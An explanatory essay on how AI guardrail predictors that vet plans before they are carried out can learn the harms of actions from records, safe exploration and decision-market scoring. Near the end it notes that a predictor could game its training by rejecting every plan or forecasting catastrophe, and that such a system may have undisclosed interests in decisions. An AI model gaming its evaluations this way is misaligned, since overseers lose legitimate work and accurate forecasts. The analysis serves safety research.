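# Learning the effects of risky actions without taking them: safe exploration and the data a plan-vetting AI needs

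## What does a plan-vetting predictor need to know, and why are records not enough?

A plan-vetting predictor is a model that forecasts the consequences of a proposed plan, so that people or a fixed rule can approve or reject the plan before anyone carries it out. Several proposals for safe artificial intelligence depend on one. In these proposals, one system drafts a plan, such as reorganising a company's database or running a chemical plant at a higher temperature, and a second system, the predictor, estimates what would follow. An approval based on a wrong estimate gives little assurance that the plan is safe.

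A predictor learns from data, and the most direct data about an action is what happened when somebody took it. But nobody should take an action that might destroy something valuable just to find out what it does. Causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from mere associations, shows what a learner can and cannot get from records. Most of the work on how to try things safely comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and observing the results. Records are the obvious place to start because reading them harms nobody.

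### Two designs that depend on forecasts

In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler proposed splitting large AI tasks, such as building a factory or developing a drug, into separate roles. Generative models (systems, such as large language models, that can produce many different outputs from a prompt) propose plans. Independent critics compare the plans and help people choose among them. Task-focused agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and schedules. Drexler stressed that these are roles, so one large system could fill several of them. The plan-vetting predictor belongs among the critics, because ranking factory plans requires knowing something about what each plan would do. A commenter on the post asked where such knowledge would come from, for instance how an agency would know which projects deserve a company's money.

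*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Scientist AI, a predictor that has no goals of its own and only answers questions with probabilities. One part of it generates causal theories to explain the observed data, and the other uses those theories to compute the probability of an answer. As a guardrail, it would estimate how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and block the action if that probability is too high. Where several theories fit the data, it averages their predictions, weighting each theory by its fit and simplicity. If two explanations are equally good and only one implies harm, the answer should reflect both.

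### Seeing an action and setting it

*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) opens with an example of what a predictor should catch. A coding agent writes a database migration, a script that changes the database's structure. The script is valid and does what the user asked, but it also removes a constraint that other services rely on, and the damage appears a step or two later. To prevent this, the predictor has to predict what the state will be over the next few steps if the agent takes this action in the current state.

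Whether a long log of past migrations is the right material for a predictor depends on which of two kinds of data it holds. Observational data record what happened when people or systems acted for their own reasons. Interventional data record what happened when somebody set an action from outside, independently of the circumstances that usually prompt it, as in a randomised trial. P(harm | a) denotes the rate of harm in cases where somebody took action a, and P(harm | do(a)) denotes the rate when a is set from outside.

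The formal version uses a structural causal model, which lists variables and gives each one a rule that computes its value from other variables and from chance. Observing the system means letting all the rules run. Performing do(a) means replacing the rule that normally produces the action with the constant a and leaving every other rule unchanged. A plan-vetting predictor needs the outcomes under do(a), because the plan itself sets the action.

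The two quantities differ when there is a confounder, a factor that influences both whether an action is taken and how it turns out. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a hypothetical medical example. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug helps the resistant patients and kills the rest. Doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, and in this population only resistant patients have high blood pressure. In the records, 74% of patients who took the drug survived, because 74% of them were resistant. Only 32% of those who did not take it survived. Yet survival would be 25% if everyone took the drug and 40% if nobody did.

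In that example, someone could find the confounder by testing for resistance, but often there is no way to find it. The usual reason, given in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026), is that recording every relevant factor can be expensive or impossible.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general result, the causal hierarchy theorem, about three layers of questions: associations (what goes with what), interventions (what happens under do(a)), and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case had somebody acted otherwise). Complete knowledge of one layer almost never answers every question in the layer above, in the sense that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models has zero probability of being an exception. The proof goes further for the step from association to intervention,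 showing that every causal model has an alternative that produces the same observational data but a different effect for some intervention.

One of their examples shows this. Half of all patients take a treatment and half recover, with no correlation between the two, so each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the records. In one possible world, the treatment does nothing, and treating everyone leaves the recovery rate at one half. In another, a quarter of patients would recover only if treated, but they never ordinarily receive the treatment. Treating everyone in that world raises the recovery rate to three quarters. Both worlds produce the same records, so collecting more of them would not help distinguish the two. If the outcome is damage instead of recovery, the second world is the dangerous one for a plan-vetting predictor, because an action looks neutral when operators have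 never applied it to the cases where it would cause damage.

Two recent papers carry the point over to learning systems. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves that a set of environments can generate the same records even though the records do not determine which policy is best, and that one informative intervention can identify the true environment. Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, put a size on the error. They consider language-model agents that coordinate several software modules, such as a payment service and a shipping service, where a hidden factor influences both the agent's action and the later outcome. In their linear model, the best predictor that observational data can yield has an average squared error of at least

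γ² ‖V μ‖²

when the action is set from outside. Here μ is the shift in the hidden factor's average between seeing the action and setting it, and V and γ describe how, and how strongly, the factor feeds into the outcome. The number of records does not appear in the expression, so collecting more of them leaves this floor where it is. The error also travels to modules further downstream, where it can grow, shrink or cancel out depending on how the modules connect.

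Causal learning from records is still possible, as Bareinboim and colleagues note. With suitable assumptions about which variables influence which, researchers can answer many interventional questions from observational data. The field's old slogan is "no causes-in, no causes-out", meaning that drawing causal conclusions requires some causal knowledge to start with.

### An invented example: deleting a database table

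Suppose a company's log holds 1,000 deletions of database tables by its engineers. The house rule is to delete a table only after backing it up. Engineers followed the rule 980 times and skipped it 20 times. A deletion counts as harmful if somebody later needs the data and cannot get it back promptly. Harm followed 1% of the deletions with a backup and 40% of those without. The overall rate in the log is

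P(harm | delete) = 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.0178, or 1.78%.

An AI agent now proposes deleting a batch of tables to free up storage. It picks them by size and by date of last use, and pays no attention to backups. Only 30% of the tables on its list have one. For this plan,

P(harm | do(delete)) = 0.30 × 0.01 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.283, or 28.3%.

That is about sixteen times the logged rate. The backup is the confounder, because engineers are more willing to delete when one exists, and it also makes the deletion less dangerous. A predictor trained on a log without a backup column would predict 1.78%, which is the right rate for the deletions engineers chose to make but doesn't help in judging the plan. More entries of the same kind would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

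If the log does have a backup column, the predictor can correct the figure. It takes the harm rate separately for tables with and without a backup, then weights the two rates by the mix in the plan:

P(harm | do(delete)) = Σ P(harm | delete, b) × P(b),

where b is the backup status and P(b) is its share among the tables on the agent's list.

| | Logged deletions | Harmful | Harm rate | Share of the log | Share of the agent's list |
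|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a backup | 980 | about 10 | 1% | 98% | 30% |
| Without a backup | 20 | 8 | 40% | 2% | 70% |

Nearly all of the corrected 28.3% comes from the bottom row, which has only 20 records. Eight of those records are harmful cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 61% for the true rate. That puts the plan's risk between roughly 16% and 43%. Rejecting the plan is probably right across that range, but the uncertainty would matter for a closer decision.

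Now suppose nobody had ever skipped the backup. The bottom row would be empty, and the harm rate without a backup could be anything from 0 to 100%. From the log, we could then conclude only that the plan's risk is between 0.3% and 70.3%.

Even the 20 records may be biased, because the engineers who skipped the backup may have had a reason, such as knowing that the table was a scratch copy. If so, those 20 tables were safer to delete than the ones on the agent's list, and 40% is too low for the agent's tables. That reason would be a second confounder within the bottom row, and the predictor could adjust for it only if somebody had written it down.

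### When ordinary prediction is enough

The logged rate and the interventional rate sometimes agree, in which case a predictor needs no causal methods. Madapathi gives three conditions for this: the predictor has access to the full state, nothing unobserved affects both the action and the outcome, and the data cover the relevant actions and states.

Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, give a formal version for robots that push and grasp objects. Write h for everything recorded before the action. Their main condition is that, once h is known, the choice of action carries no further information about how each possible action would turn out. A second condition, called positivity, is that every action of interest has some chance of occurring in every relevant situation. With two more technical assumptions, the next state s′ then satisfies

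p(s′ | h, a) = p(s′ | h, do(a)).

Records need to include the facts that influenced the choice of action, not every fact about the world. For example, a robot's log can omit a block's mass if whoever chose the push didn't know it either. By this standard, logs from an AI agent whose every input is recorded are better data than logs from engineers who make decisions in unrecorded conversations.

Positivity is harder to satisfy. Yang and colleagues point out that a policy which always makes the same choice in a given situation provides no evidence about the alternatives, even without confounding. A team that never deletes without a backup follows such a policy. The remedies Yang and colleagues list for hidden confounding include recording the missing inputs and randomising the actions. Randomising would also fill the empty row in the table, but the team would have to delete some database tables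 without backups.

Madapathi's experiments on small artificial systems of 10 or 20 variables suggest that predicting the effects of actions remains difficult even without confounding. At about half of the steps in the training data, an outside intervention set a randomly chosen variable to a random value, so confounding was not an issue. A planner then used a learned model to simulate each of six candidate actions for three steps, discarded those with an unsafe predicted outcome, and declined to act if none remained. Madapathi scored the excess of unsafe choices on a scale where 0 is a planner that uses the true rules and 1 is a planner that assumes nothing will change. A model with an explicit causal structure scored 0.25 on the 10-variable systems and 0.41 on the 20-variable ones, while the best models without such a structure scored 0.31 and 0.53. These are toy systems, so we can infer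 little from the scores about real databases.

### Can a system that never acts learn about causes?

Critics of the Scientist AI use the theory above to object to the whole design. A correlation between A and B can arise because A causes B, B causes A, something else causes both, or the data contain a skewed selection of cases. Telling these apart requires either causal assumptions or action. A reinforcement learning system can act and learn from the results, but the Scientist AI only estimates probabilities from existing data and is trained without feedback on the effects of its answers. The critics conclude that no amount of data will give it the causal models its designers want.

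The premise is sound, since it is close to the causal hierarchy theorem. But the conclusion also depends on two debatable claims, that causal assumptions are hard to obtain and that all existing data are observational.

Some causal assumptions are easy to justify. Causes generally come before their effects, and people are usually right when they use causal language about ordinary matters. Bengio and colleagues note that language models are trained on many implicit examples of causal reasoning, because people write about causes and justifications. The critics answer that time order settles very little, and that a system that takes its causal beliefs from people only indexes existing knowledge and doesn't do science. For a guardrail, an index may often be enough. Engineers have written a great deal about deleting tables without a backup, and a predictor that had learned from this writing would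 not need the company's 20 records to rate the plan as risky. The critics' objection is stronger for actions that nobody has written about.

The other reply is that passive data need not be observational, as Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. A scientific paper reports interventions and their results, and these are still interventional data when a model reads the paper instead of running the experiment. The same is true of a programmer's account of tracking down a bug.

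In one test of passive learning, an agent imitated an expert who first intervened on each of five linked variables and then used the results to maximise one of them. The training examples left out every system in which variable D influenced variable E. At test time, the agent faced systems where D was either the strongest influence on E or on the path from the strongest influence to E. It ran its own interventions, found the link, and earned close to the best possible reward. In a separate test, a language model with 70 billion parameters was given four worked examples of an experimental strategy. When the examples included explanations, the model applied the strategy to a kind of feature that had never been the relevant one in those examples.

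This is good evidence that a system can learn how to experiment from text. It is weaker support for the Scientist AI, because the agents still had to intervene at test time to discover the new link. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge this and add that confounding remains a challenge for passive learners. A predictor that never acts can use experiments other people have reported, but if nobody has run the experiment it needs, it is not allowed to run it, even if it has learned how.

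The designers accept this. *The Scientist AI*, an overview from LawZero (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues), states that the system LawZero is now building performs no experiments. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system averages across them and does not try to find out which is true. In the table example with an empty bottom row, one theory might put the harm rate without a backup at 40% and another at 1%. With equal weights, the answer would be 20.5%. That figure accurately reflects the system's uncertainty, but it will not change until somebody supplies new evidence.

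### Safe exploration and the conflict

A learner can get new evidence from data that another decision-maker generated, or by acting and observing what follows. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) calls the first off-policy learning and the second online learning. If the other decision-makers all avoided an action, their data cannot directly show its effects, and somebody has to try it. Safe exploration means learning by trying actions while keeping the chance of serious harm low.

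For a plan-vetting predictor, the two halves of that definition conflict, because the predictor learns most about an action from trials of it, and the actions it most needs to judge are the ones nobody should try. Producing the 20 records that made the correction possible involved eight harmful deletions. If the engineers had been more careful, there would have been less harm, but the predictor would have had less to learn from and its forecast for the agent's plan would have been worse. A company can survive losing eight tables, but it cannot run 20 trials of an action that might cut the power to a hospital, even though a forecast for that action matters far more.

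## How much harm must a learner risk to find out which actions are harmful?

The company in the table example incurred eight harmful deletions in estimating the risk. A better learner might have caused less harm, but no learner can always avoid causing harm. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate why in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". A learner has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever (reward is the number by which reinforcement learning scores an outcome), and the other to low reward forever. The learner cannot tell which is which from anything it can observe beforehand.

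If each action is equally likely to be the good one, any choice carries a 50% chance of permanent loss. More computing power would not improve the odds, because the learner has no information about which action is good until it tries one, and that first choice permanently decides the outcome. Suppose we add a third action, doing nothing, which gives a modest reward. A learner that always does nothing is safe, but it never reaches Heaven. So any guarantee of high reward requires a further assumption.

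### Assuming that mistakes are recoverable

Most learning theory assumes that a learner can recover from any mistake. Some of it assumes that the learner returns to its starting state at intervals, as a game restarts after a loss. Other work assumes ergodicity, which means that the learner can eventually get from any state to any other. Ergodicity rules out traps, states from which no later action can recover what was lost. Without traps, a learner can explore by favouring the states it has visited least. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that most physical systems would break before such exploration got very far. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a weaker condition that is sometimes enough, that the learner can leave every state and reach the states where the best policy settles, but fatal states violate this condition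 too.

Resets make failure survivable, but the learner still has to fail. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) gives a lower bound on how often. In its construction, each episode begins with a choice among N actions, of which one is valid. An invalid action forfeits the whole reward of the episode, H. Over T episodes, the expected loss of any algorithm in the worst case is at least

(H/4) × min(T, N).

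With 100 candidate actions and at least 100 episodes, that equals the loss from 25 failed episodes. This is acceptable for a laboratory robot that can be reset after each failure, but not in a hospital, where failures can't be undone. Plaut and colleagues add that a sufficiently general system will meet real-world situations that its laboratory training did not include.

A third version of the assumption is less obvious because it is part of how the learner is scored. The learner is scored only on how well it does from wherever it has ended up, so a learner in Hell counts as a success, since all its remaining actions are equally bad. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that even a careful learner cannot meet this lenient standard safely in dangerous environments.

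### Why an asymptotically optimal agent tries everything

The lenient standard is called asymptotic optimality, and it goes back to Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value is the reward it can expect from now on, with later rewards discounted and the total rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Write V\*(h) for the best value anyone could achieve after the history h, and V(h) for the value of the agent's own policy. The agent is asymptotically optimal in the strong sense if

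V\*(h) − V(h) → 0 with probability 1 as the history grows,

and if this holds in every environment that a computer program could describe. The weak sense requires only that the average gap shrink to zero. Both values are measured from h onwards, so past losses do not count. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, had already observed that such an agent must explore every trap, because a trap might contain hidden treasure.

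Cohen, Catt and Hutter need one assumption about the true environment, which they call No Heaven. They assume that no course of action brings the agent's value ever closer to 1. The agent may occasionally receive maximal reward, but it cannot receive near-maximal reward forever.

The "try everything" lemma follows from this. It applies to any policy that a program could compute, any recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring, and any number of steps m. With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will infinitely often follow that policy for m steps from that kind of situation.

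The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent opens a certain valve five times and then never again, although it keeps getting the chance. A second environment could behave exactly like the real one until the sixth opening and then pay the maximum reward forever. In that environment, opening the valve once more has a value of 1. Because the agent never opens it again, its experience is the same as in the real environment, where No Heaven keeps its value below 1. The gap between these values never closes, so the agent is not optimal in the second environment. But a program could describe that environment, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in it. It must therefore open the valve a sixth time, and the same argument applies to the seventh.

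The main theorem follows quickly. Let E be any event, such as the destruction of the agent. Suppose that opportunities to cause E keep recurring, in the sense that there is a recognisable situation from which some fixed policy causes E within k steps with probability at least ε. By the lemma, the agent takes this opportunity again and again. After N separate attempts, the probability that E has still not happened is at most

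(1 − ε)^N,

which tends to zero. With ε = 0.001, it is about 37% after 1,000 attempts and less than 0.005% after 10,000. So, with probability 1, either E happens or the opportunities to cause it run out. For weakly optimal agents the result is slightly weaker: either E happens or the opportunities stop making up a steady share of the agent's time.

When E is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world loses a lot of capacity if it can no longer reach any state in which it is destroyed. For example, an autopilot that cannot crash the aircraft no longer controls it. For other events, people may want the agent to lose the opportunity to cause E. If E is a power cut at a hospital, engineers can satisfy the theorem harmlessly by denying the agent access to the breakers.

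The theorem doesn't specify when the destruction will happen, and it concerns idealised agents. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no agent a computer could run is asymptotically optimal in this sense. The theorem's proof also relies on environments that hardly anyone takes seriously. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether a jump from high enough would turn into flight, a possibility that an asymptotically optimal agent would have to test. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a particular robot will do next year, but a good reason not to make eventual optimality a design goal where traps exist.

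Approximations of these agents behave as the theorem suggests. Cohen and colleagues tested three of them in a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. Over 20 simulations, the agents explored until they fell into traps. They earned less than an agent that left exploration to a mentor, a trusted person or system it could ask what to do.

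### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

An agent could instead weigh each possible environment by its probability, as a Bayesian agent does. It starts with a prior probability for each environment, updates these probabilities on what it observes, and chooses the actions with the highest expected value. Cohen and colleagues give an example of the consequences.

Action 0 always pays 0.5. Action 1 pays nothing before some unknown step and 1 at every step from then on. The agent starts with a 50% probability that the switch never comes, a 25% probability that action 1 pays from the very first step, and the remaining 25% spread thinly over later steps. Each step's reward counts for 0.9 times the one before. An agent that never tries action 1 has a value of 0.5. If it tries action 1 once at the start, and goes back to action 0 should that fail, its value is

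0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875.

So early exploration is worthwhile. Now suppose that the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every switch up to that step, and the probability that the switch never comes rises to 102/103, or about 99%. Another trial is then worth at most

(102/103) × 0.9 × 0.5 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than 0.5. The agent never tries action 1 again. If the switch was due at step 150, the agent will earn half of what it could have earned, forever. No later observation will correct it, because action 0 pays 0.5 whether or not the switch has come.

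The agent has made no reasoning error. Given the theorem, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop exploring at some point. In their example, a failed trial loses the agent only half a unit of reward, and an agent that also had to allow for a disaster would have less reason to continue. An agent that stops exploring does not have to try everything, but it may stay wrong about the actions it has stopped trying.

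### How many harmless trials does it take?

The theorem concerns infinite time, whereas testers want to know how much harm a finite number of trials will cause. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, consider a learner with several actions, some of which cause damage with an unknown probability. The learner drops an action the first time it causes damage. If the probability of damage is μ, the learner takes the action 1/μ times on average before dropping it, so rarer harms take longer to appear. However small μ is, the learner identifies each unsafe action after exactly one harmful event. Castellano and colleagues accept that a learner with no prior model of the system cannot detect unsafe actions without taking them. If people are willing to tolerate a low rate of damage, the learner needs to see several harmful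 events before it can rule out an action.

The opposite task is to show that an action is safe. If the true rate of harm is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no harm in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, and warns that seeing no adverse effects does not show that a treatment has none. The rule can also mislead in the other direction. As *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, drug regulators use it to assign a frequency to side effects that come to light only after approval, which can make a very rare effect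 look common if the original trials were small.

Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 harmless trials. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, running all 30,000 would cause 30 harmful events on average. Testers who stop at the first one would cause only that one, after about 1,000 trials, but they would have no proof of safety. The same calculation for other true rates gives:

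| True rate of harm | Average number of harms in 30,000 trials | Chance of a clean record | Average number of trials if testers stop at the first harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 | about 1 in 11 trillion | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 5% | about 9,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 74% | about 25,900 |

Even an action ten times safer than the target fails the test about a quarter of the time.

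Smaller tests provide little evidence about rare harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers using a 520-prompt safety benchmark to tell whether a model's rate of harmful output is 1 in 1,000 or half that. If no output is harmful, the odds of the higher rate are multiplied by only 0.77, so someone who began at 50% would still put the higher rate at about 43%. Kaur also shows that more revealing trials can replace many ordinary ones. Suppose a test causes harm 90% of the time if the system is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is acceptable. One run without harm then shifts the odds as much as roughly 4,400 harmless outputs would in the benchmark example. But such a test is revealing because it will probably cause harm if the system is dangerous, so it is useful mainly where the harm can be contained.

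All of these figures assume that the trials resemble the cases that matter. In the table example, 30,000 harmless deletions of backed-up tables would put no limit on the harm rate for tables without a backup. The testers must also know which harm to look for. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) put an upper bound on the probability that the next session with an AI system will show a type of failure nobody has yet seen. On about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, their method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify, with 95% confidence, that this probability was below 10%. Such a bound doesn't limit how much harm a new failure could do, and Li and colleagues point out that no amount of sampling can limit the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited harm.

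### Does it help to separate the predictor from the actor?

The theorem applies to a plan-vetting system even though the predictor takes no actions of its own, because it covers whatever determines the actions. The planner, the predictor and the approval rule jointly determine them, so together they make up one policy. If that policy had to be asymptotically optimal, the approval rule would eventually have to let through every kind of plan, including plans that might destroy something irreplaceable.

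The system does not have to risk such harm if it gives up optimality and rejects plans whose effects the predictor has not learned. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) study such an agent, which judges each policy by the worst forecast among its most probable world models (models that predict what the environment will do next). They prove that, for any event in a class the designers choose, the designers can make the agent cautious enough that it will almost certainly never be the first to cause that event, even if they do not know how to define it formally.

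Caution makes the system refuse good plans. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a learner that can carry out a task or abstain. The reward for abstaining is always 0, while the reward for carrying out the task is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. They first show that caution is necessary. In some environments, a learner that always acts in the first round, however unfamiliar the situation, has an infinite expected loss compared with the best choices.

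The paper's second result concerns the limits of caution. In an example with 1,000 rounds, every situation is very unfamiliar, and there are two possible worlds. Carrying out the task always earns a reward of 1 in one world and −999 in the other, and the learner can only find out which world is real by acting. Acting once loses 999 if the world is bad, while always abstaining misses out on 1,000 if the world is good. If situations become more unfamiliar in proportion to the number of rounds, no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss per round will shrink to zero as the number of rounds grows.

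Liaw and Plaut find an algorithm that learns safely when most situations are fairly familiar. It assumes that similar situations have similar outcomes, which limits how much harm a trial can do in a situation close to a familiar one. Its usefulness for vetting plans depends on whether this assumption holds, and it may not, because two database migrations that differ by a single line can have very different effects.

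The separated system still needs data. In Cohen and Hutter's design, the agent can hand a decision to a mentor, and the guarantee does not cover the mentor's actions. If an action ever causes the event for the first time, that action will almost certainly be the mentor's. Cohen and Hutter similarly criticize earlier methods that plan for the worst case within a known margin of error. To know the margin for every state, somebody must already have observed the failure states that the method is supposed to avoid. A predictor that only reads records relies on whoever took the recorded actions to have observed those states.

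## How can the predictor be corrected about plans it has rejected?

Once a company starts using a plan-vetting predictor, its forecasts influence which actions people take, and therefore which records it can later learn from. If it wrongly approves a plan, the plan goes ahead, something breaks, and the log gains an example of the mistake. But a wrongly rejected plan is never carried out, so the log looks the same as it would after a correct rejection.

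Suppose the predictor approves 9,000 plans in a year and rejects 1,000. Nine of the approved plans cause harm, so the company knows that the harm rate among approvals is 0.1%. Perhaps 900 of the rejected plans would have caused harm, or perhaps only 50. The company's records would be the same in both cases, although in the second case the predictor blocked 950 harmless plans. Retraining on the year's outcomes might correct a few rejections of plans that closely resemble approved ones, but it would do little for plans unlike any the company has approved.

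### Selective labels in lending and bail

Banks and judges have the same difficulty. A bank learns whether an applicant would repay only if it makes the loan, and a judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that defendant would have come to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases get a recorded outcome, or label.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) dealt with this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail decisions in New York City. They trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court if released. In their simulation, following the algorithm's ranking would have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear.

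To get these figures, Kleinberg and colleagues had to use the behavior of released defendants to estimate how jailed defendants with similar records would have behaved. The estimate is too optimistic if judges jailed people for good reasons that the files omit. To check it, they relied on cases being assigned to judges almost at random. Lenient judges release many people whom stricter judges would have jailed, so the outcomes of some borderline cases are known.

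A company that sends every plan through one predictor with one threshold has no lenient judge to approve the borderline plans that the predictor rejects, so it has no data on their outcomes.

### Why honest forecasts require every action to be possible

Economists have studied a version of this problem in which the forecasters are experts who want to be paid. A scoring rule pays forecasters according to what they forecast and what then happens. It is strictly proper if forecasters can maximize their expected payment only by reporting their true beliefs. Such rules work well for weather forecasts, which don't affect the weather. In a decision market, experts forecast the result of each available action, and a decision maker uses the forecasts to choose an action. Robin Hanson, who proposed these markets, suggested scoring the forecasts for the chosen action and cancelling the rest.

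*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how this rewards lying. In its example, a company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market currently forecasts a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to report agrees about wind but believes the chance for solar is 1/3. If the expert says so, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast has not improved. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the expert expects to gain 2/9 of a point for improving the solar forecast.

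A predictor trained only on the outcomes of executed plans could have a similar incentive. If training penalised it for each error and its forecasts determined which plans went ahead, it could avoid every penalty by rejecting every plan.

Chen, Kash and colleagues prove in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that a market can make honest forecasting strictly optimal only if the decision maker gives every action a positive chance of being executed. In the proof, two experts disagree only about an action that has no chance of being chosen. Nobody will observe that action's outcome, so any given report earns both experts the same expected score. The same report is therefore best for both, but it cannot match both experts' beliefs.

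If every action has a positive chance, there is a simple way to make honesty pay. Let d(a) be the probability that the decision maker executes action a, and let s be any strictly proper score. The forecaster receives

s(forecast for a, outcome) / d(a)

if the decision maker executes a, and nothing for the other forecasts. The expected payment for each action is its probability times a score divided by that probability, so the probability cancels out. The forecaster expects to earn as much as if the decision maker tried every action and scored every forecast, and so has no reason to influence the choice. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked than others, students will neglect the unlikely ones unless those carry proportionally more weight.

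Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) point out in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that forecasters do not need to know the probabilities in advance, as long as they trust that none of them is zero.

### What random execution would cost

If the company gives each of its 1,000 rejected plans a 0.1% chance of being carried out, it will carry out, on average, one plan a year that the predictor judged dangerous. It will multiply the score for the predictor's forecast about each such plan by 1,000. In about 37% of years it will carry out none, and in about 26% it will carry out two or more.

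These scores are very noisy. Suppose the penalty for a forecast is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where harm counts as 1 and no harm as 0. If the predictor correctly gives every rejected plan a 90% chance of harm, a harmful execution adds 0.1² × 1,000 = 10 points to the total penalty, and a harmless one adds 0.9² × 1,000 = 810. The total averages 90 points a year, with a standard deviation of about 256.

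If the predictor is badly wrong, and only half of the rejected plans would cause harm, a rival that forecast 50% for each plan would outscore it by an average of 160 points a year. But the standard deviation of that yearly gap is about 431 points, so it would take about 29 years for the average gap to reach twice its standard error.

The company could lower the chance of execution to 0.01%. It would then execute one rejected plan every ten years on average, but it would learn ten times more slowly. The expected harm per observed outcome would not change. The multiplier would rise to 10,000, and Chen and colleagues prove that the decision maker's worst-case payment has no limit if the chance of some action can come arbitrarily close to zero.

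It would be sensible not to test plans that might do irreparable damage, but the predictor would then have no incentive to predict the effects of those plans accurately. It could also avoid being tested on any plan by predicting a catastrophe.

People may not believe that the company would carry out random execution. Chen and colleagues concede this for the much milder case of a manager choosing between two software developers, because managers prefer to hire the faster one. A promise to execute a plan that is 90% likely to cause harm is even harder to believe.

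### Scoring forecasts against a proxy

Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, avoid random execution by having experts forecast a signal about an action instead of the action's outcome. The signal, such as an early and unreliable test result, is known only to the decision maker, who scores the experts against it. Since the score doesn't depend on which action is taken, the decision maker can always choose the one that looks best.

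In their simulations, the signal is positive with probability 2/3 if the action would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. Applied to plan vetting, the signal could be the verdict of an independent reviewer who flags 2/3 of harmful plans and 1/3 of harmless ones. A predictor that believes a plan has a probability h of causing harm should then forecast a flag with probability

(2/3) × h + (1/3) × (1 − h) = (1 + h)/3.

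The forecast is about 63% for h = 90% and about 37% for h = 10%. The company can calculate h from the forecast and score the predictor on all 1,000 rejected plans without executing any of them.

The method assumes that the signal is correlated with the real outcome and, given that outcome, independent of the experts' own signals. It also assumes that the decision maker reports the signal truthfully. A decision maker without a signal can get one from an adviser who receives a share of the profits. The decision maker can also get one from two people by rewarding them for agreeing with each other, after correcting for agreement that carries no information. In both cases, the people who provide the signal must not collude with the forecasters.

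In exchange, the company gives up testing the forecasts against what happens. If the reviewer and the predictor learned from the same incident reports, and those reports exaggerate the danger of a certain kind of migration, the predictor will score well by sharing the reviewer's mistake. The formula above also requires knowing how often the reviewer flags harmful plans and how often it flags harmless ones. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, the decision maker learns how to use the signal by observing the outcomes of the actions it selects. A company that did the same would learn how reliable its reviewer is on approved plans but would have to assume that the reviewer is equally reliable on rejected ones.

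### Training that ignores consequences

All these schemes assume that the forecaster cares only about its score. In Boutilier (2011), *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, a mayor asks a weather forecaster whose relative owns a banquet hall whether to rent the hall for a ceremony or hold it in the park. The mayor can remove the forecaster's temptation to predict rain by offering a payment that offsets the forecaster's interest in the decision, but needs to know how large that interest is. An AI system's developers may not know whether it has such interests, let alone how large they are.

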